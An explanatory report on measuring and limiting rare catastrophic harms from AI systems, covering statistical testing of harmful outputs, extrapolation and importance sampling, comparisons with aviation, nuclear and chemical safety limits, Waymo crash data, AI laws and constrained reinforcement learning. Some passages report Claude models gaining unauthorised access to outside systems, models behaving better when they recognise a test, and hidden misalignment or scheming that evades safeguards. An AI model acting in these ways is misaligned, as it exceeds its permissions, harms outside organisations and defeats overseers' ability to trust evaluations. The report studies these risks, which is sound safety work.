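If the test is clean, the tester can reject any value of p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≤ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 billion tasks without a catastrophe, or 300 years of A's use, to bound A's catastrophe rate at one in a billion with 95% confidence.

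Even then, A would probably fail, because with a true rate of exactly one in a billion, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 billion tasks without a severe harm. A system would need a true rate of about one in 28 billion to have a 90% chance of passing.

300 copies of A could finish the test in a year, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. But someone would have to write billions of realistic tasks and build a simulation in which a catastrophe could happen harmlessly. Testing on real customers instead would expose them to the catastrophe the developer is trying to measure.

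Published safety tests for language models are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gave no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 0.14%, or one in 701. If it gave none on a set of 520 prompts, the rate could be up to 0.57%.

A 313-prompt test would miss a harm as common as A's minor ones 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a harm rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. Developers could report the bound next to every clean result without further testing, so that readers would be less likely to take a clean result as proof that the system never fails.

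### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even when a test produces no harm, some queries come closer to producing it than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that the test was too small to reveal. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the model to write it.

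Their Gumbel-tail method then has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and read off the score.
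5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries by fitting a straight line. The fit is based on extreme value theory, which is also used to model insurance losses above a high threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

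Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of queries rises tenfold. Extending the line gives:

| Queries after release | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found nothing worse than a one-in-10,000 chance should therefore expect a much more dangerous query among 100,000.

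The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 chemical and biological hazards. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each hazard, so they could compare each forecast with the actual maximum in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, the share was 72%.

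Across all settings, the forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny, but even tiny probabilities matter to a developer with billions of queries.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. This is good evidence for fitting the tail separately, but the Gumbel-tail estimates still need a safety margin.

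Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption is weakest for people trying to misuse a model, because they will change their queries when the first attempts fail. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, and the researchers checked them only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Even at that ratio, forecasting A's one-in-a-billion catastrophe would take a million test queries. Like other extrapolations, the forecasts would miss a catastrophe from an unrelated cause.

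### Importance sampling

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring one accurately can take a lot of computation when many different answers would count as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by giving five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They took one answer to each request by choosing the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful.

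| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. A buyer who compared the two models on a standard test could choose the wrong one for a service with millions of users.

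The last column doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful answers. One bad answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count. To find the actual probability for each request with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

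Here k is the number of answers, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model under test gives answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the sampling model gives it. The judge sets h(xᵢ) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose there is one possible harmful answer, which the model under test gives with probability 0.0001 and the sampling model with probability 0.2. In 500 draws, the sampling model gives it about 100 times. Each of those counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is

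100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001

which is correct. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would have produced no harmful answer 95% of the time.

In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A 20-fold reduction would cut the 3 billion tasks for A to 150 million, or 15 years of use. The reduction tends to be larger for rarer outputs, so A might need even fewer tasks.

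The smallest estimates are hard to verify. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 direct samples, but with that many samples, even a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. One of their estimates is about 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm. In theory, the estimates are correct on average as long as the sampling model can produce every answer that the original model can. But if the original model fails in a way that the sampling model almost never does, 500 draws will probably miss that failure.

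The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't apply it to commercial models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using a second model. They sample from the original and, partway through its answers, shift more of the sampling to the unfinished answers that look more likely to end in harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare probability into a product of larger probabilities that are easier to measure. It also proposes a scoring method for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

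If the developer knew how A's catastrophe happened, testers could estimate its probability with far fewer runs by measuring each step separately. In the previous section's example, A skips a confirmation in one task in 100,000, and one skip in 10,000 sets off the catastrophe, which makes the overall rate one in a billion. Testers would expect about 100 skips in 10 million ordinary tasks, and about ten catastrophes if they then staged 100,000 skips in a simulation. They could estimate the overall rate by multiplying the two measured rates, using about 10 million runs instead of the 10 billion needed to observe ten catastrophes directly. But this test measures only the risk from skipped confirmations, and the staged skips have to resemble real ones.

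### Outputs and consequences

Extrapolation and importance sampling both estimate how often a model produces a certain output, but not how much damage that output does. The same dangerous instructions may cause no harm if a curious student gets them and kill many people if a well-equipped group does. Angell and colleagues' judge scores answers in five steps from 0 to 1, but they count any score of 0.75 or more as harmful, so the resulting probability combines answers whose consequences could be very different.

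*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures to expect after release by multiplying such a probability by the number of queries. It uses three definitions of failure. The strictest includes only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of cases, which adds 61,000 failures per million queries under the broadest definition and none under the strictest.

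### Tests that differ from real use

These calculations describe the system's behaviour only on the kinds of task in the test. Suppose A passes 3 billion test tasks, but one real task in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of. If A causes a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 such tasks, its overall rate is one in 10 million, 100 times the bound. More tests of the familiar kinds would not reveal the problem.

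Small changes in the wording of a request can also affect the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

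Predicting risk across many wordings worked better. Forecasts based on 30% of the reworded requests closely matched the worst-case risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the split appears to have been random, which would put versions of nearly every original request in both groups.

A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. This invalidates the rule of three, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and its main disagreement was over evaluation awareness (METR, 2026).

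### Harms that nobody recognises

A clean test is also uninformative if harm occurs and the judge misses it. If the judge catches a share s of harmful outcomes, and its misses are random, the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

A judge that catches half of the harms doubles the number of tasks required. If the judge always misses one kind of harm, the test places no bound on how often that kind occurs.

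False alarms distort the results in the other direction. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. That is close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge that Angell and colleagues used probably has a lower false-alarm rate, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, but it could still make more errors on one model's answers than on another's.

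Developers can struggle to find serious incidents even in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts that involved internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case later, while gathering records to share with METR.

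Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search presumably included many transcripts in which the model couldn't have reached an outside system. A low rate is reassuring only if the system had a real opportunity to do harm in the tasks counted.

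### Arguments in place of counts

Some catastrophes cannot be sampled. For example, nobody can let an AI system attempt to take over a company's computers a billion times under realistic conditions. Developers then have to argue from what the system can do, what it might try to do and what would stop it, much as insurers use scenarios for disasters missing from their records.

The argument is strongest when it rests on a physical or technical limit. If A can't reach any bank account, it can't empty one, and the developer doesn't need to run 3 billion tasks to establish that. But the developer can be wrong about what A can reach, as in the security tests with an accidental internet connection. An argument that a model lacks the skill to do harm is weaker, because the testers may have failed to bring the skill out or the model may have hidden it.

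Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all their behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, details of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

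To turn such claims into a rate, somebody would have to put numbers on them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006, or 0.06%

But a misaligned model capable of causing a catastrophe might also be good at evading safeguards. If safeguards failed 90% of the time against such a model, the result would triple to 0.18%. Analysts can disagree widely about each number, and they have no record of failures to check their estimates against.

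In a review for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

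The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it removed nothing. Even so, the review is a useful example of how little evidence there can be for a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the methods might have missed a higher risk, a finding of low risk is only modest evidence that the risk was low.

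A judgement that depends on limited capabilities also becomes less reliable with each stronger model. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

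## How do safety-critical industries and AI rules set limits by severity?

Anthropic and METR could agree that a catastrophic risk was "low" without having a number for how low it should be. Aircraft manufacturers have such a number for each type of failure, based on how bad the failure would be.

### Aircraft failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts possible failures of an aircraft's systems by the severity of their effects. Guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives each class its own limit:

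| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

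Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures, because the FAA accepts standard industry practice instead. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA expects a thorough analysis.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

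(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure separately, not to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible failures of this kind, each at the limit, together they would cause one accident per million hours, the same rate the British authority had attributed to all causes.

Nobody could verify a probability this low by flying the aircraft, since the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if 1% of those failures come from a cause that disables both systems, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for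 shared causes, such as a fire or a design error.

It also has rules that no calculation can override. A single failure must not lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems. In one of the FAA's worked examples, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply because one of them can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and has a 0.4% chance of being present, above the 0.1% limit for such hidden failures. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

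If one task counted as one flight hour, System A would only just meet the limits for minor and catastrophic failures. But a developer that ran 10 billion tasks a year could then cause ten catastrophes a year and still comply.

### Core damage and large releases

US nuclear regulation puts separate limits on two stages of the same accident. The first is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. The second is a large early release, in which enough radioactive material escapes, before people nearby can evacuate, to cause early deaths. The usual benchmarks are once in 10,000 reactor-years for core damage and once in 100,000 for a large early release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these frequencies as stand-ins for its public health goals.

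The two are linked, because a release normally requires both core damage and a failure of the containment building:

release frequency = core damage frequency × chance that containment fails early

A plant at the core damage benchmark meets the release benchmark only if containment holds at least nine times out of ten. Suppose an operator halves the core damage frequency to 1 in 20,000 but doubles the chance of containment failure from 10% to 20%. The release frequency stays at 1 in 100,000, so the plant still meets both benchmarks.

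The NRC would probably object anyway. Its guidance on plant changes asks operators to keep a reasonable balance among four layers of defence: preventing accidents from starting, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material and protecting the public. A change shouldn't significantly weaken any of them. The NRC doesn't accept risk estimates as the only evidence that a change meets this standard, because the estimates leave out failures that nobody has foreseen. It also warns operators against relying too heavily on procedures to compensate for weaker equipment.

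Regulators struggled to define a "large" release. In 1986 the NRC suggested that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but its staff later recommended that it stop trying to define them, because the limit was stricter than the health goals. Several other countries chose a measurable amount, 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, because a larger release could force people nearby to move away for a long time.

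### Frequency-number curves

The FAA puts an accident that kills two people in the same top category as one that kills 300. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites often make finer distinctions with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, which shows how many accidents a year kill at least N people, for each number N. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with damage measured in deaths.

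Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a limit at one point on the curve in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people would happen more than once in 5,000 years. If A's catastrophe killed 50 people, its rate of once a century would be 50 times the limit. A site that meets the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

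To extend such a limit to other sizes of accident, a regulator can use a formula:

F(N) ≤ k / N^a

On a chart with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −a. Analysts often draw a line with slope −1 through the British point, which makes k equal to 50/5,000, or 0.01. The Netherlands long used a steeper line for hazardous sites, with slope −2 and k equal to 0.001. The last two columns multiply the number of deaths by the permitted frequency:

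| Deaths | Permitted frequency a year, slope −1 | Permitted frequency a year, slope −2 | Expected deaths a year, slope −1 | Expected deaths a year, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

A line with slope −1 allows a site the same number of expected deaths whether they come in small accidents or large ones. The Dutch line gives extra weight to large accidents. It treats one accident with 100 deaths as equivalent to 100 accidents with 10 deaths each, although the smaller accidents kill ten times as many people in total.

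In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff objected to any formula that weights an accident by its number of deaths alone. They argued that an accident's effect on society also depends on what people learn from it. A train crash that kills many passengers may change little, because people already understand the risks of trains. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but led to years of opposition to nuclear power and expensive new rules, because people took it as a sign that reactors were more dangerous than experts had claimed. No single exponent *a* on the number of deaths would give the right weight to both accidents. Slovic and colleagues preferred to estimate the important consequences directly.

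This is a strong objection to using the exponent as a measure of public concern, but a weaker one to limiting large accidents separately, since a regulator may have other reasons to do so. For example, a disaster with 1,000 casualties can overwhelm every hospital in a region, so some patients may die who would have survived a smaller accident.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Self-driving cars provide the best data on how often an AI system causes harms of different severity. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June:

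| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's reported reductions, and the intervals from the exact Poisson method it uses. The upper end of the interval for serious crashes is about 14 times the lower end, but it is still less than a sixth of the human rate, so three crashes are enough to establish a large difference.

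Waymo's crashes are rarer and milder than those of human drivers. About 1.6% of its injury crashes (3 of 183) were serious, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. An evaluator who assumed the human ratio would have expected about ten serious crashes.

The total number of crashes would be a poor measure, because Waymo must report any contact that causes even slight damage. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such bumps. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars were likely to be serious enough for a police report (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). The IIHS counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million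 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average only 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven, and about 7% of the time they would have none by chance.

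If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were 80% lower than that of human drivers, it would need to drive around 630 million miles to have an 87% chance of a convincing result. A result is convincing here if human drivers would match it less than 5% of the time. The same test for injury crashes takes only about 1.7 million miles, because human drivers have 377 times as many injury crashes as fatal ones.

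Waymo includes deaths in its serious injury category because, if it counted only the people who survived, a car that turned every serious crash into a fatal one would seem to have improved.

The figures combine many versions of Waymo's software, and the comparison leaves out motorways. They are strong evidence about ordinary crashes on city streets, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a faulty update making thousands of cars fail on the same day.

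### AI laws and company frameworks

Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly concern much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

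That is close to the British threshold of 50 deaths, but SB 53 has no counterpart to "once in 5,000 years". Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe them in the framework. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition would usually exclude an agent that killed 100 people through an ordinary software error, or a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate deaths. Developers must report some less severe incidents to the state, such as losing control of a model when anyone is injured.

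The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, in numbers or in words. They also define their own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable. The code sets no numerical limit on probability or severity. Signatories also agree to report much smaller harms, within 10 days of a single death and within 15 days of serious harm to someone's health.

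In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing a model that reached "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI had to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It did not put a number on "sufficiently". It handled lesser harms through other policies, such as its usage rules.

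Anthropic described catastrophic risks in similar terms when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The policy matched dangerous capabilities with required safeguards. Anthropic revised it in early 2026 to rely more on regular risk reports, which rate the remaining risk in words such as "low". Anthropic, too, leaves most lesser harms to its usage policy.

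| Rule | Severity threshold | Probability limit | Harms below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None | Mostly outside the law, except some incident reports |
| EU code of practice | No number | None; developers set their own criteria | Reports of serious incidents, including single deaths |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Other company policies |
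| Anthropic | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | None; risk rated in words | Other company policies |

An incident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's SB 53 but below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A large developer therefore can't meet its obligations under the law by managing only the disasters that OpenAI's definition covers.

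### The case for a probability limit

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities or by an estimate of the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two. A capability threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a weapon. A risk threshold would limit how much a model may raise the probability of a given amount of harm.

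Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because people ultimately care about harm. A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. It also lets the company direct its safety spending to the largest risks and change its safeguards as better ones become available.

The main objection to a strict limit is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Bank regulators suspected banks that modelled their own losses of doing this. Somebody would also have to decide how to weigh the harms against a model's benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to do that than companies.

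They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If 100 groups attempt such an attack each year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than about one in a million. The developer would then look for the capability level at which a model gives that much help, and require stronger safeguards from that level up. With only ten groups, the permitted increase would be ten times as large. Nobody knows how many groups there are, so the threshold would be quite uncertain, but other people could see and challenge the assumption.

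*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, where there isn't enough data for exact probabilities. Assessors also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Bands avoid claiming more precision than the evidence supports, but they can be too wide to show whether a system complies. If assessors put the frequency of a disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, they can't tell whether it meets a limit of 1 in 5,000.

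### When severe harm has no definition

A developer also needs to decide what counts as severe. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It published this claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises DeepMind for not defining severe harm or explaining why it left out lesser harms.

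In other work, DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and argued that society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers replied that DeepMind has to choose a definition until society agrees on one, so that others can check its argument. Their review set the threshold for severe harm at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

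The definition affects whether the argument works. DeepMind had claimed that to cause severe harm, a model would need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved deception. Knight Capital had a trading failure in 2012, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

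CrowdStrike's update is a good counterexample under the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's is not, because the firm lost less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers required. If an incident had to "significantly harm humanity" to count as severe, DeepMind could reasonably argue that neither qualified.

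## How could separate limits be written for an AI system?

A developer who has settled on a definition of severe harm can build it into training. In a CMDP, each severity class can have its own cost and limit. With three classes, the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C1(π) ≤ d₁, J_C2(π) ≤ d₂ and J_C3(π) ≤ d₃

J_C1 is the expected number of minor harms, J_C2 the expected number of severe events, and J_C3 the expected number of catastrophes, so the three limits are frequencies.

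In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained simulated video game characters under limits of this kind. Each limit applies to a score that is 1 when the character does something the designer wants to restrict and 0 otherwise, so the designer can require that the character spend at most 1% of its time in lava. With other kinds of score, developers sometimes have to train a system without limits first to find out what total is normal.

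Counts also can't be negative, so safe behaviour can't offset harm. Peng and colleagues trained a language model under an average that let safe answers offset unsafe ones, and about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

### Where the weights come from

Each limit has its own multiplier. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, training then maximises the reward

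r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − λ₃c₃

and adjusts each λ separately. For any fixed set of multipliers, this is an ordinary weighted sum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the weighted and constrained problems lead to the same set of best trade-offs.

Suppose A's developer could earn $2 more for each extra minor harm the first limit allowed, and $50,000 more if the limit on catastrophes rose by 0.001 catastrophes a year. The multipliers would then be $2 per minor harm and $50 million per catastrophe, so training would treat one catastrophe as equivalent to 25 million minor harms. This ratio follows from the limits and from how much A could earn by exceeding them, without anyone having chosen it.

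Under the single budget, the developer fixes the exchange rate at one million, and training adjusts only the overall penalty:

λ × (minor harms + 1,000,000 × catastrophes)

With a single combined limit, λ falls when A's minor harms halve, and the penalty for a catastrophe falls with it. With separate limits, only λ₁ falls. If A then starts skipping confirmation steps and the catastrophe rate exceeds d₃, λ₃ rises until the rate comes back down. Separate limits prevent A from offsetting more catastrophes with fewer minor harms, provided training can measure the catastrophe rate.

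A developer can't get the same result by finding the right multipliers once and then using them as fixed weights. Take the delivery robot with a budget of 20, and suppose that the fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 30, while the slow one has a reward of 6 and a cost of 10. The best policy takes each route half the time, and the right multiplier is 0.2:

fast: 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

slow: 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 4

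Both routes score the same, so a robot trained only on these scores could take the fast one every time and exceed the budget by 50%. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids it by letting the system observe the current multipliers, so its behaviour can change with them.

Suitable fixed weights are also hard to find by trial and error. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty sizes for each restriction on a character that had to reach a goal:

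| Restrictions | Training runs | Runs that met the limits and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | several |
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 |

A developer can set the multiplier for a language model after training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generate several answers to a prompt and choose the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the multiplier. Expected cost never rises as λ rises, so they can find λ with a binary search on a small set of prompts. They use only one cost. The search would be harder with three, because changing one multiplier can affect all three costs.

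### Stricter kinds of limit

Separate limits on averages still allow individual runs to exceed them. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead sets a hard budget for every run. As in one of the earlier robot experiments, the system observes how much of its budget is left, and a large penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out. In theory, an infinite penalty ensures that no run exceeds the budget, as long as some policy can keep every run within it.

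In practice, the penalty has to be finite. Three standard algorithms modified this way stayed within budget in every test run on a simulated pendulum, while versions with a limit on the average did not. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over budget. In another test, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced overruns, but penalties of 10,000 or more caused new ones, probably because such large numbers make training unstable.

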